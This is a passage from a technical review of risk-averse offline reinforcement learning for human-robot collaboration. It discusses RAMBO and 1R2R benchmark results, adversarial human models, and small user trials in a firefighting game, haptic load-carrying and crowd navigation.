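A risk measure applied to a single fitted model can miss hazards that are rare in the data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tested this in an offline driving task with a hazardous shortcut. A planner that applied CVaR to a single fitted model was unsafe as long as the data contained few observations of the hazard. If no crash has been recorded, the fitted probability of a crash is zero, so CVaR gives crashes no weight. A planner that applied CVaR to a set of plausible probabilities avoided the shortcut from the start. A robot that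 learns from recordings of a few dozen people has the same problem with rare habits, because the recordings contain few or no examples of them.

### Benchmark results and later improvements

Rigter and colleagues tested both algorithms mainly on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings in which simulated robots run, hop or walk. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to expert control. In 2022, RAMBO scored a total of 826 over twelve datasets, while the best earlier algorithm in the comparison scored 773. Without the adversary, RAMBO's total fell to 694, although results on some datasets were best with λ set to zero. RAMBO did badly at steering a robot through mazes. It totalled 67 over six datasets, while an algorithm that used no model of the environment totalled 378.

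These robots move deterministically, so they are a poor test of how an algorithm handles randomness. Rigter and colleagues therefore tested 1R2R on two problems with random outcomes as well: exchanging currency before a deadline and choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients. CODAC, in the table below, is an earlier risk-sensitive algorithm that does not use a model of the environment.

| Algorithm | Currency, worst 10% of runs | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% of runs | HIV, average |
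|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| 1R2R without reweighting | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

In the currency problem, reweighting doubled the return in the worst tenth of runs but lowered the average return by about a fifth. In the HIV problem, it improved both returns. The benefit of the ensemble is less clear, since the difference in the currency problem is small and the HIV results for a single model varied a lot between training runs.

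1R2R did poorly on some recordings that mixed mediocre and expert control. When strong random forces pushed a walking robot, it scored 10.8 in the worst tenth of runs, while a simple algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions scored 60.2. Recordings of human teams are likely to be mixed too, because some people are much better at a task than others.

Later work has beaten RAMBO's scores and found its caution hard to control. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried other values of the weight λ, which was originally only 0.0003. On the dataset they describe in most detail, raising it to 0.005 made no clear difference to the estimated returns, but at 0.05 the estimates fell sharply, and at 0.1 training collapsed. Their replacement, ROMI, trains the model to predict a next state about as bad as the worst one within a chosen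 distance of the recorded next state. A larger distance makes the policy more cautious, and training stayed stable when they varied it from 0.01 to 10. ROMI scored 954 on the twelve datasets, against 804 for RAMBO in the same comparison.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the alternating loop because RAMBO treats the model as fixed when it updates the policy, although the model is about to change in response. Their algorithm, ROMBRL, makes the policy a leader that takes the model's response into account. They also tested the trained policies with noise added to the robots' movements, equal to 5 percent of each change in state. RAMBO's average score over nine datasets fell by 20 percent, from 82.7 to 66.0, while ROMBRL's stayed at about 93. MOBILE, an algorithm without a robust objective,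 lost only 11 percent. A policy trained for the worst case can thus be fragile when the disturbances differ from those it was trained against. RAMBO's adversary acts mainly where data are missing, whereas the noise also affected familiar situations, where much of the variation in a person's behaviour occurs.

The main dispute about 1R2R is whether to apply a risk measure at every step. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) applies one to the total return instead, and objects that errors in a learned model can compound over many steps. Rigter and colleagues chose stepwise risk partly because it needs only short simulations, which limit this compounding. They concede that it can make a policy too conservative, and although they trained 1R2R on stepwise risk, they judged it by the worst tenth of whole runs.

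*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) poses a more basic challenge by dropping the pessimism altogether. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, maximises the average return over an ensemble of models and lets the policy use its memory of the current run to work out which model fits. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading cautious algorithms, and it set new records on seven. It did best with low-quality recordings. It needed simulated runs of 64 to 512 steps, because short ones made it overestimate its returns.

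### Putting all the uncertainty in the person

None of these benchmarks includes a partner who makes choices. Rigter suggests using a learned human model "in the spirit of" the two algorithms but does not explain how. The rest of this section proposes one way to do it, and the arguments about it are based on reasoning, not experimental results.

RAMBO and 1R2R treat the whole environment as uncertain. In collaboration, the designer usually understands the mechanics much better than the person. As before, let T be the function that gives the result of both partners' actions, and let π_H be the human model. The designer keeps T fixed and lets only π_H vary. The robust objective becomes

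max over π of min over π_H in U of V(π, π_H, T),

where U contains the human models that stay close to the one that best fits the recordings. Each recorded step must include the recent history h, the robot's action a_R and the person's action a_H. The algorithm is then:

1. Fit an ensemble of human models to the recordings. Each gives the probability of every human action, given h and a_R.
2. Start from a recorded moment and let the current policy choose a_R.
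3. Choose a_H pessimistically. In the RAMBO version, draw it from an adversarial human model. In the 1R2R version, average the ensemble's probabilities, then shift probability towards the actions with the lowest value, making none more than 1/α times as likely as before.
4. Use T to compute the next state, store the step, and repeat from the new state for a few steps.
5. Update the policy and the critic to raise the return.
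6. In the RAMBO version, also update the human model to reduce λ × V minus the average log probability of the recorded human actions.
7. Go back to step 2.

The model gradient becomes simpler because there is nothing in T to adjust. It is now the average of (r + γ × V(s′) − Q(s, a_R)) × ∇ log π_H(a_H | h, a_R), which makes human actions more likely if they turned out badly for the robot.

Holding the mechanics fixed keeps the robot from training against physically impossible disasters. In an unfamiliar situation, RAMBO's original adversary could make a table jump across the room, and the robot would prepare for that. With the mechanics fixed, the adversary can do no worse than a person physically could. If the list of human actions is short, the 1R2R version can also compute the reweighting exactly, without drawing samples.

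Suppose a robot can offer an object quickly or slowly. The ensemble's average prediction is a probability of 0.80 that the person will reach for the object, 0.18 that they will wait and 0.02 that they will step into the arm's path.

| Robot's action | Person reaches | Person waits | Person steps in | Average | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick offer | 8 | 5 | −20 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Slow offer | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

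The reweighting raises the probability of stepping in to 0.10 and of waiting to 0.90, and lowers that of reaching to zero. A robot that maximises the average offers the object quickly, while the risk-sensitive robot offers it slowly.

Disagreement within the ensemble affects this calculation only through the average. If half the models assign stepping in a probability of zero and half assign it 0.04, the result is the same as if they all assigned it 0.02. When the models predict bell curves, differences between their centres always widen the combined prediction, but when they predict probabilities for a list of actions, the differences can cancel out. A designer who wants extra caution where the models disagree must add it separately.

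1R2R also mixes the models again at every step, so the simulated person may behave like one model at one step and like another at the next. Ni and colleagues draw one model and keep it for the whole simulated run, which would give the robot a consistent partner.

### The adversary can become a saboteur

RAMBO deliberately leaves the adversary free outside the data, so that the policy stays close to what the recordings cover. With a human model, the simulated person then responds to any unfamiliar robot action in the most harmful way possible. The robot will therefore avoid every action that the recorded robot did not try, including those that people would have welcomed. It would behave like the robot car in Swamy and colleagues' study that never tried to merge in front of the person.

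Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of caution with two slot machines. The recordings show that one pays out half the time and contain nothing about the other. A sufficiently cautious algorithm plays the first machine forever, even if the second is much better. Their algorithm tries the second machine a few times and then settles on the better one. It loses little if the second machine is worse, but trying something new on a person can do much more harm.

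Sabotage is possible even in recorded situations, because the constraint on the human model is an average. If ξ is 0.01, the adversary could change the person's behaviour slightly everywhere, with a distance of 0.1 in each situation. It could also leave 99 percent of the recorded situations alone and completely rewrite the behaviour in the remaining 1 percent. Dangerous moments, such as when both partners hold the object, may take up only a small part of a recording, so the constraint restricts the adversary least there.

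The weighted sum that RAMBO uses in practice can also change abruptly. Take the quick offer again, but suppose that the recordings show people reaching 80 percent of the time, waiting 20 percent of the time and never stepping in. For this single decision, the adversary minimises

w × (expected value) − Σ f(a_H) × log π_H(a_H),

where f is the recorded frequency of each action. The weight w is λ multiplied by how much more often the situation occurs in the simulation than in the recordings. The exact solutions are:

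| Weight w | Reaches | Waits | Steps in | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 7.4 |
| 0.03 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 16% | 27% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 8% | 63% | −10 |

The adversary does almost nothing until its weight λ reaches about 0.037. Beyond that, the simulated person starts doing something no recorded person did, and soon does it most of the time. This resembles the sudden collapse that Qiao and colleagues observed in RAMBO, although their experiments involved many steps and neural networks. The threshold also depends on how rare the situation is in the recordings. If the situation is a hundred times as common in the simulation as in the recordings, a λ of 0.0005 is enough to produce the third row.

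The 1R2R version has the opposite weakness, because it largely ignores behaviour that has almost no probability under the models. The designer must therefore choose between a robot that prepares for sabotage and one that overlooks rare habits, or set a separate limit for each situation.

### Left, right and the empty middle

In both papers, each model predicts a bell curve for the next state. Rigter warns that this does not suit environments where the possible outcomes form separate clusters, as human choices often do.

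Suppose half the people in the recordings reach 20 centimetres to the left and half 20 centimetres to the right. The best-fitting bell curve is centred in the middle, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. It puts 38 percent of reaches within 10 centimetres of the middle, where nobody reached, so the robot may offer the object there. More recordings will not help, because they lead to the same curve. An ensemble will not reveal the error either, because all its models will fit that curve.

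A model that gives a probability to each action on a list, as in the construction, avoids the problem for choices such as left or right, but the designer has to write the list. Timing, speed and force are still continuous, and they may also form clusters, for instance if some people grab an object at once and others finish what they are doing first. Rigter recommends more flexible generative models for such cases.

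### People respond to the policy

RAMBO's guarantee assumes that there is one true environment and that the recordings came from it. That is reasonable for a robot's joints and motors, but people respond to the robot's policy. In the table-carrying task, if the recorded robot always gave in, the recordings don't show how people respond when it insists.

Including recent history in the human model helps, but few recorded histories will match any given one, so the data become sparser and the adversary has more unfamiliar situations to exploit. The history also leaves out anything that happened before the recording began, such as what a person has heard from colleagues about the robot.

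The adversarial human model responds to the policy during training, but always to lower the robot's return. Chen and colleagues make the policy better at anticipating that response, but do not make the response more human. A real partner usually wants the task to succeed and will often compensate for the robot's mistakes. The adversarial model never does, so the robot cannot learn when it is safe to rely on such help.

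### Choosing how cautious to be

The designer still has to choose λ or α. Rigter and colleagues ran RAMBO with three combinations of settings, tested the policies in the real benchmark environment and reported the best combination for each dataset. They also tuned 1R2R by testing. This method would be awkward for a collaborating robot, because people would have to work with several versions, including some that are reckless or too timid to be useful.

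Rigter and colleagues also chose RAMBO's settings without such tests, by checking whether the critic's estimates stayed stable and reasonable in size during training. The total score on the twelve robot datasets fell by only 5 percent, from 826 to 786. With a human model, however, stable estimates would show only that training had gone smoothly. Even a robot that always waits for the person to act would probably have very stable estimates.

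## What happened when cautious policies were tried with people?

Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming*, came close to testing Rigter's proposal. They learned a model of human-robot teams from a fixed set of recordings, estimated how wrong the model might be, used a risk measure to choose a policy, and tried it with 26 people who were not in the recordings. The policy only decided whether the person or the robot's own software should drive, though, and didn't control the robot's movements.

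### The firefighting game

In the Firefighter Robot Game, a person and a robot have ten minutes to put out as many fires as they can among nine simulated trees. The robot can run out of water, and the mission ends early if its battery goes flat or it overheats near the flames. The robot refills its tank from a pool. Only the person can keep the pool full, which requires steadying an unstable tap and repairing leaks. The person must also drive the robot and spray the water in manual mode, but the robot does both itself in automatic mode.

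The recordings came from *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* (Chanel, Roy and colleagues, 2020). Eighteen engineering students each played four missions while the software chose the mode at random every ten seconds. The researchers recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks, heart activity and where the players looked. They found that automation could help players with low scores and hurt players with high ones, which is a reason to adapt the mode to the player.

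Random switching also produces recordings of both modes with good and bad players at all stages of the game, so the data don't have the kind of gap in coverage that kept Swamy and colleagues' robot car from ever merging.

### From recordings to a policy

Angelotti and colleagues described each ten-second step by the mode, whether alarm messages were on, and whether the team was "performant". They couldn't observe the team's performance state directly, so they inferred it from the final scores. They labelled every step as non-performant in the lowest-scoring quarter of missions and performant in the highest-scoring quarter. They used the middle half, where a team's state presumably changed more often, to learn how the state changes over time. These labels are crude, because a good player can still play badly during some steps.

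The researchers then trained four classifiers, one for each combination of mode and alarm setting, to predict the hidden state from the player's heart activity, gaze and keystrokes and from the state of the game. On players left out of training, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two states) was 66 to 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

A POMDP can use such a poor classifier if it includes how often the classifier is wrong. These are the test counts for manual mode with alarms on:

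| True label | Classified as non-performant | Classified as performant |
|---|---|---|
| Non-performant | 113 | 43 |
| Performant | 71 | 105 |

The classifier recognised a performant team in 105 of 176 steps, or 60 percent. Because this figure is an estimate, the researchers replaced it with a Dirichlet distribution, which covers a range of possible percentages and narrows as the counts grow. Its standard deviation here is about 4 percentage points. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of error rates from these distributions. For each set, they estimated how the hidden state changes, using expectation maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between inferring the hidden states and refitting the model. This gave them 10,000 plausible POMDPs.

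The model built from the raw error rates shows why switching between manual and automatic modes might help. With alarms on, a performant team puts out 0.74 fires per step in manual mode and 0.49 in automatic. A non-performant team puts out 0.29 in manual mode and 0.33 in automatic. For that team, automatic mode lowers the chance that the mission ends at the next step from about 1.9 percent to 0.6 percent. So the person should drive unless the team is probably doing badly.

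The researchers solved this one model with six discount factors to get six candidate policies. A lower discount factor makes a policy plan less far ahead, which can protect it from errors in a model learned from little data. To choose among the candidates, the researchers adapted a method called *Exploitation versus Caution*. *An Offline Risk-aware Policy Selection Method for Bayesian Markov Decision Processes* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2021) introduced it for problems without hidden states. The method tests each candidate in many models drawn from the posterior and ranks the candidates by a quantile of their results. Here each candidate played 10,000 simulated missions in each of the 10,000 models. Each candidate updated its belief with the original model even when another model generated the observations, so the results also reflected any loss in performance from wrong beliefs.

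The quantile was 0.5, which is the median. The table shows simulated scores for three of the candidates and for random switching.

| Policy | Mean | Median | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.97 | 23.7 | 26.0 | 11.8 |
| Discount factor 0.98 (chosen) | 23.8 | 26.1 | 12.0 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 23.3 | 25.1 | 13.6 |
| Random switching | 19.6 | 21.7 | 9.9 |

The chosen policy had the highest mean as well as the highest median, so a designer who maximised the average would have picked it too. The median is hardly a cautious measure, since it ignores how bad the worse half of the results are. With policies ranked by the lower quartile, the top choice would have had a discount factor of 0.99.

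### Twenty-six new players

Each new participant played one mission under each of four policies, in varying order. The first was the adaptive policy. The second also came from the data, but through a simpler model that treated the classifiers' output as the true state. This policy kept the robot in manual mode all the time, which surprised the researchers. The third switched modes at random, and the fourth always kept the robot in automatic mode. Scores are numbers of fires.

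| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 17.9 | 9.6 | 4 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Always manual | 22.7 | 7.6 | 6 | 18.0 | 22.5 |
| Adaptive | 23.4 | 5.7 | 14 | 18.5 | 24.0 |
| Always automatic | 25.6 | 5.0 | 9 | 25.3 | 27.0 |

The adaptive policy beat random switching by 5.5 fires on average (p < 0.05). Constant manual mode also beat random switching significantly, and did not differ significantly from the adaptive policy. A power analysis had indicated that the study needed at least 30 people, but the researchers stopped at 26, when the estimated power reached their target. If they based that estimate on the results so far, the p-values are somewhat too low, because estimated power is high when a difference already looks significant.

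The adaptive policy looks better on the measures a cautious designer cares about. Its lowest score was more than twice the lowest score in constant manual mode, and its scores varied less. But each lowest score comes from a single mission. The variance in manual mode was 1.8 times the variance under the adaptive policy, and a standard test for two independent groups of 26 would require a ratio of about 2.2 for the difference to be statistically significant.

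Participants rated how smoothly the team worked at a median of 4.5 with the adaptive policy and 4.0 with random switching, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). Ratings were 2.0 for constant manual mode and 5.2 for constant automatic mode. Constant automatic mode was also the least demanding, with a median workload of 40, compared with 61 to 71 for the others.

ISAE-SUPAERO, the Toulouse engineering school where the team worked, announced that Angelotti's thesis would aim to show that an adaptive system beats both full manual and full automatic control, but this trial did not show that it beats either. Angelotti and colleagues leave constant automatic mode out of their main comparison because it was not learned from data and because a human operator has to stay alert and in control in critical missions. The need for an alert operator may be a good reason not to use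 automatic mode, but the reward counted only fires, not whether the operator stayed alert and in control.

The learned policy may have missed this option because the mode could change every ten seconds in the recordings, so no player could rely on the robot to keep driving. In the trial, participants said that in constant automatic mode they could concentrate on the water supply because they were confident in what the robot would do. The model has no variable for that confidence, so it could not predict the benefit of leaving the mode unchanged.

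### Was it the caution that helped?

The trial cannot show that risk-sensitivity caused the gain. It did not include a second learned policy chosen without a risk measure, and choosing by average simulated score would have led the researchers to the same policy. Part of the gain may have come from no longer changing the mode at random, since staying in manual mode throughout achieved most of it.

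The trial shows how much a new group of people can differ from the recorded one. With the same random switching, the original players averaged 22.1 fires and the new ones 17.9, a significant difference nearly as large as the gain from the adaptive policy. The classifiers' balanced accuracy also fell sharply with the new players, to between 50 and 60 percent. In manual mode with alarms on, the classifier recognised a performant team 38 percent of the time, down from 60 percent. In automatic mode with alarms off, it labelled 167 of 168 non-performant steps as performant.

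The researchers say they developed the risk-sensitive method because they anticipated such problems, but the posterior gave these problems almost no probability. A fall from 60 to 38 percent is nearly six posterior standard deviations. The posterior was too narrow because it treated each ten-second step as independent evidence, although the steps came from only a few people. As a result, the 10,000 models differed from one another far less than the new players differed from the old ones. A designer could widen the posterior by resampling whole participants instead of steps.

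The average belief that a team was performant still correlated with the team's score across 153 missions (ρ = 0.33), perhaps because the POMDP combines many unreliable observations before it changes the mode.

### When both partners hold the load

*Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control for Haptic Assistance* (Medina, Lee and Hirche) presents a risk-sensitive controller for a robot that moves a heavy object together with a person. The design draws on research into human movement, including *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010), which models people themselves as sensitive to the variance of a movement's cost. *Disagreement-Aware Physical Assistance Through Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control* (Medina, Lorenz and colleagues) then tested an improved version with 19 people, and *Synthesizing Anticipatory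 Haptic Assistance Considering Human Behavior Uncertainty* (Medina, Lorenz and Hirche, 2015) reinterpreted the results.

The robot learns a model that predicts the person's path as a mean position μ with a variance σ². In one dimension, and leaving out speed, its cost J adds up the following over the next 0.2 seconds:

Q × (μ − x)² / σ² + R × u²,

where x is the object's position, u is the robot's force, and Q and R are weights. In a narrow passage, people take nearly the same path every time, so σ² is small and the robot holds firmly to that path. In open space σ² is large, and the robot gives way more easily.

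The model also has a variance for the person's *force*. If the robot's help were perfect, the person would not have to push at all, so Medina and colleagues treat any push as random noise with a mean of zero and call its variance disagreement. They estimate it from earlier runs and from the last 0.05 seconds, and use whichever is larger. The robot then minimises

−(2/θ) ln E[exp(−θJ/2)] ≈ E[J] − (θ/4) × Var[J].

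This is entropic risk again, written for costs instead of returns. A negative θ makes the robot risk-averse, because variance then adds to the score it minimises, while a positive θ makes it risk-seeking.

For a single step in which all the weights equal 1, the robot's force per unit of distance from the predicted position is 1 / (2 + θv), where v is the disagreement. Here is what three robots do as disagreement grows:

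| Robot | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, θ = −1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Risk-neutral, θ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk-seeking, θ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The risk-averse robot pulls harder when the person disagrees with it, because its objective penalises leaving the predicted path but not opposing the person. In a simulation with a partner who pulled the other way, the risk-averse robot made the conflict worse, while the risk-seeking one almost stopped pulling.

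In the experiment, participants held a handle and moved a simulated 90-kilogram object through a maze. One part had moving obstacles, which the model did not include, and the other was a narrow, curved channel. With each of seven controllers, they made one run without help and one with help. The robot learned from both, and the researchers evaluated a third run. The model therefore came from the same person who used it, so the test did not involve strangers. These are the averages for five of the controllers:

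| Robot | Helpfulness, from 1 to 6 | Robot's force against the person (N) | Person's power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.90 | – | 0.61 |
| Ignores all variance | 3.42 | 3.15 | 0.58 |
| Risk-neutral | 3.58 | 2.91 | 0.52 |
| Risk-averse | 3.92 | 2.72 | 0.39 |
| Risk-seeking | 4.11 | 1.29 | 0.54 |

Participants rated the risk-averse, risk-seeking and passive robots as significantly more helpful than the one that ignored variance. The risk-seeking robot had the highest rating, but the researchers do not report a significant advantage over the passive or risk-averse robot. The risk-seeking robot also opposed people significantly less than any other active robot, although pulling gently improves a robot's score on this measure.

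People exerted 36 percent less power with the risk-averse robot than with the passive one. However, the difference across all seven controllers was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the risk-averse robot was not significantly better than the risk-neutral one. The controllers did not differ significantly in completion time. The magnitude of θ was a hundred times larger for the risk-seeking robot than for the risk-averse one, so the experiment did not compare equal amounts of caution and boldness.

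In their first report, Medina and colleagues suggested that a robot should switch between risk-aversion and risk-seeking depending on the situation. By 2015, they favoured risk-seeking for most physical assistance. They argued that risk-aversion reduces effort only if the human model is accurate, which they considered very unlikely because human behaviour is so complex. They made an exception for a robot that teaches a movement by guiding the person's hand, because it should resist deviations.

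This is a difficulty for Rigter's proposal, which recommends a cautious objective because the human model may be wrong. If the cost function penalises leaving the predicted path, a cautious robot will try to keep to that path even if the prediction is wrong.

### Walking among people

The same kind of objective makes a robot give way when the cost function is different. Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting*, used entropic risk to steer a mobile robot through a crowd. The robot's cost function includes a penalty for coming close to people. A neural network called Trajectron++, trained on recordings of pedestrians, generates 30 possible futures for the next 4.8 seconds, and the robot replans every tenth of a second.

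The researchers first ran simulations with replayed recordings of real pedestrians. Raising the risk parameter from 0 to 1 made the robot's closest distance to a person vary less from run to run, with the standard deviation falling by 11 to 24 percent in three scenes. In the most crowded scene, with 36 to 54 people at any moment, the cautious robot could not get near its goal. The replayed pedestrians could not react to the robot, so they never made room for it.

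In a simpler simulation, the robot and one pedestrian were about to meet at a crossing. The robot let the pedestrian go first more often as the risk parameter increased. Raising the collision penalty, or applying it at greater distances, kept the robot farther away but did not consistently make it yield. This suggests that a risk-sensitive objective can encourage yielding in a way that a larger collision penalty cannot.

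The researchers then tested a real robot with five people, who walked to assigned places without knowing exactly where the robot was going. They compared two kinds of forecast, each with and without risk-sensitivity. One forecast was the same whatever the robot planned to do, and the other predicted how people would respond to each plan the robot was considering.

| Forecast | Risk-neutral | Risk-sensitive |
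|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot's plan | Unsafe | Too conservative |
| Responds to the robot's plan | No collisions | No collisions, best average performance |

When the forecast ignored the robot's plan, the robot did not perform well with or without risk-sensitivity. Predicting how people would respond made it safer and more efficient, and adding risk-sensitivity improved the results further. This is relevant to the adversarial human model in the previous section, in which people respond to the robot only by making things worse. But the robot made only five runs in each setting. Even with no collisions in the ten runs that used responsive forecasts, the true collision rate could be as high as about one in four.

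### Comparing the trials

| Task | People | Included a risk-neutral version? | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting game | 26 | No | 5.5 more fires than random switching, but no significant gain over constant manual mode |
| Moving a heavy object | 19 | Yes | Less opposing force with a risk-seeking robot, but no significant saving in effort over the risk-neutral robot |
| Walking among people | 5 | Yes | Best average performance with risk-sensitivity and responsive forecasts, in five runs per setting |

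The trial with the most people cannot isolate the effect of caution. Among the collaboration studies, only the one on moving an object varied the attitude to risk while keeping the rest of the controller unchanged, and its participants rated the least cautious version highest. In another study, You and colleagues tried their robust planner with ten people. Kwon and colleagues' cup-stacking trial did not vary the robot's own caution.

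Some later work uses risk measures differently or addresses related problems without them. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) calculates CVaR over the possible positions of a person receiving an object from a flying robot, to help decide whether the robot's existing plan is still acceptable. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) ran a 28-person test of a robot that adapts to its partner. The choice of policy had a very large effect on the team's reward, but one of the policies was optimised for the *negative* of that reward, so the overall result doesn't show how much adaptation helps.

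All these trials are small for judging caution, which is supposed to prevent rare bad outcomes. With 26 missions per policy, the worst tenth is two or three missions. Researchers would need about 430 independent runs with each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accidents from 10 to 5 percent of runs.

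## How wide a range of human behaviour should the robot prepare for?

A robot with a cautious objective can guard only against behaviour that its human model includes. If the model's range is too narrow, the robot fails as soon as someone makes an ordinary mistake. A range that is too wide makes the robot wait for accidents that never happen, like the handover robot that stayed back from everyone because one partner in twenty might step into its path. You et al. varied the width of this range and tested the resulting policies with people.

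### Ten people and a forgotten component

In the repair task, the person must fetch a component from a toolbox before each of the two joint repairs. The robot can see where the person is but not whether they are carrying a component, and it doesn't know whether they would rather start with the left or right device.

To generate human behaviour, You and colleagues let a planner control both partners and work out the value of every joint action. The noisily rational formula, with a temperature T, turns these values into probabilities. The probability of a human action is the sum of the probabilities of all the joint actions that contain it. A person with only two options, one worth a point less than the other, picks the worse one 3 percent of the time if T is 0.3 and 12 percent if T is 0.5. If T is 0, they pick only among the best actions.

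The planner stores this behaviour as a *finite-state controller*, a kind of flow chart. Each node gives the probabilities of the person's next action, and the next node depends on what the person does and sees. To keep the chart small, the planner leaves out any action with a probability below 10 percent.

The robot plans against an equal mixture of two charts, one for each preference. Because it cannot see which node the person is at, it solves a POMDP and infers from the person's movements which device they are heading for. With T at 0.3, for example, it waits at the left device while the person visits the toolbox, and crosses to the right device only if the person goes that way. You et al. call such a policy robust, but it maximises the average return over the mixture and uses neither a worst case nor a risk measure, so its caution comes entirely from the range of behaviour in the human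 model.

Ten people played a computer game version of the task, with eight rounds for each of three robots and at most 30 steps per round. The researchers also tested the robots with erratic simulated partners, generated with T = 0.5.

| Temperature in the robot's human model | Success with people | Success with erratic simulated partners | Time to compute the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 14% | 2 minutes |
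| 0.3 | 81% | 79% | 38 minutes |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 108 minutes |

With the narrowest model, three of the ten people never finished a round, while with either wider model everyone finished more than half of their rounds. The widest model did best with simulated partners, but those partners were generated at the same temperature as the model, so the robot had in effect planned for exactly them. With people, it did slightly worse than the middle model, by five rounds out of 80, which could easily be chance. Six participants preferred the middle robot and four the widest. You et al. suggest that planning for overly erratic people may make a robot seem indecisive, though they say it would take more participants to find out.

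Preparing for a wider range of behaviour also uses more memory. When the researchers limited each chart to 200 nodes, the robot with T at 0.5 succeeded with only 53 percent of the simulated partners, while the robot with T at 0.3 succeeded with 71 percent. A chart that includes more actions at each node branches faster, so it reaches the node limit before the simulated person has finished the task.

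Many failures of the narrowest model began when people forgot to pick up a component, noticed only when they needed it, and had to go back to the toolbox. The simulated people in that model choose only the best actions, so they never make this trip. Because the model did not account for the trip, the robot got stuck in a loop and the round failed, and a risk measure would not have helped.

The robots with wider models recovered from the same slip because those models included enough imperfect actions to cover it, even though nobody had specified in the planner that people forget components.

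These human models came from a planner, not from recordings of people. You et al. point out that the robot's side of the method works with human policies from any source, but a learned model would cover a different range of behaviour. Temperature makes low-penalty mistakes common and high-penalty ones rare. Forgetting a component has a high penalty because it requires a whole extra trip, yet people often did it. Recordings would show how often people forget, provided that the people recorded had the chance to.

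### Excluding what people almost never do

To plan for a worst case without assuming that the person is trying to cause harm, a designer can restrict the simulated person to actions that are likely enough under the human model. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) develops this idea for a robot that drives around a walking person.

The most cautious prediction covers every place the person could reach. At 0.6 metres per second, that is a circle with a radius of 3.6 metres after six seconds, which may leave the robot nowhere to go. A Bayesian predictor instead assumes that the person is walking to one of a few known goals and estimates the probability of each, so the robot avoids only the person's probable positions. If the person is going somewhere else, the predictor can assign high probability to the wrong positions.

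Bajcsy's method uses the same human model, but only to decide which actions to rule out. With belief b, the allowed actions in state s are

{ a_H : Σ b(g) × π_H(a_H | s, g) ≥ δ }, summed over all goals g,

where δ is a threshold that the designer chooses. Every action that passes counts as equally possible, and the robot avoids every position that the person could reach by a sequence of allowed actions.

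Suppose one goal lies 45 degrees to the person's left and the other 45 degrees to the right. As in Bajcsy's example, the model predicts a bell curve of headings around the direction of each goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The table shows which headings pass each of two thresholds, given as probability densities per radian.

| Belief in the left goal | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
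| 50% | 146° left to 146° right | 78° left to 78° right |
| 90% | 158° left to 109° right | 103° left to 21° right |

With the low threshold, the robot rules out little more than the person turning back, and its belief makes only a modest difference. With the high threshold and a confident belief, it rules out the person walking straight to the right-hand goal, even though it still gives that goal a 10 percent chance. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) warn in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, an earlier version of the work, that too high a threshold makes the predictions too optimistic in this way.

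The robot also updates its belief about the person's goal along each imagined path. Someone who has walked left for two seconds has probably chosen the left goal, so from then on the robot prepares for fewer headings to the right. If it kept using its initial belief, it would plan for a person who picks a new goal at every step, which is a milder form of the problem with rectangular uncertainty sets.

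According to Bansal and colleagues, the restricted set is wide enough if every action whose probability is above the threshold for the real person is also above it under the robot's belief. The set then contains every position the person can reach through such actions. So the model doesn't need to get the probabilities right, as long as it separates likely actions from unlikely ones.

In simulations where the person walked towards a known goal with varying amounts of randomness, the restricted set covered about 45 percent of the full worst-case area. This was roughly twice the area of the Bayesian prediction, but the restricted set contained the person's true path more reliably. Bajcsy then simulated people who walked to unknown goals or around obstacles missing from the robot's model. The less likely their behaviour was under the model, the more often the Bayesian predictor missed them,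 while the restricted set remained more reliable.

Bajcsy also ran the three predictors on a real wheeled robot, with a person who walked to a point midway between the two known goals. The robot swerved out of the test area when it used the full worst case, collided with the person when it used the Bayesian predictor, and changed course early and got past when it used the restricted set. The demonstration covered only one situation, chosen to expose the weakness of the Bayesian model, so it is little evidence of how often each predictor would fail.

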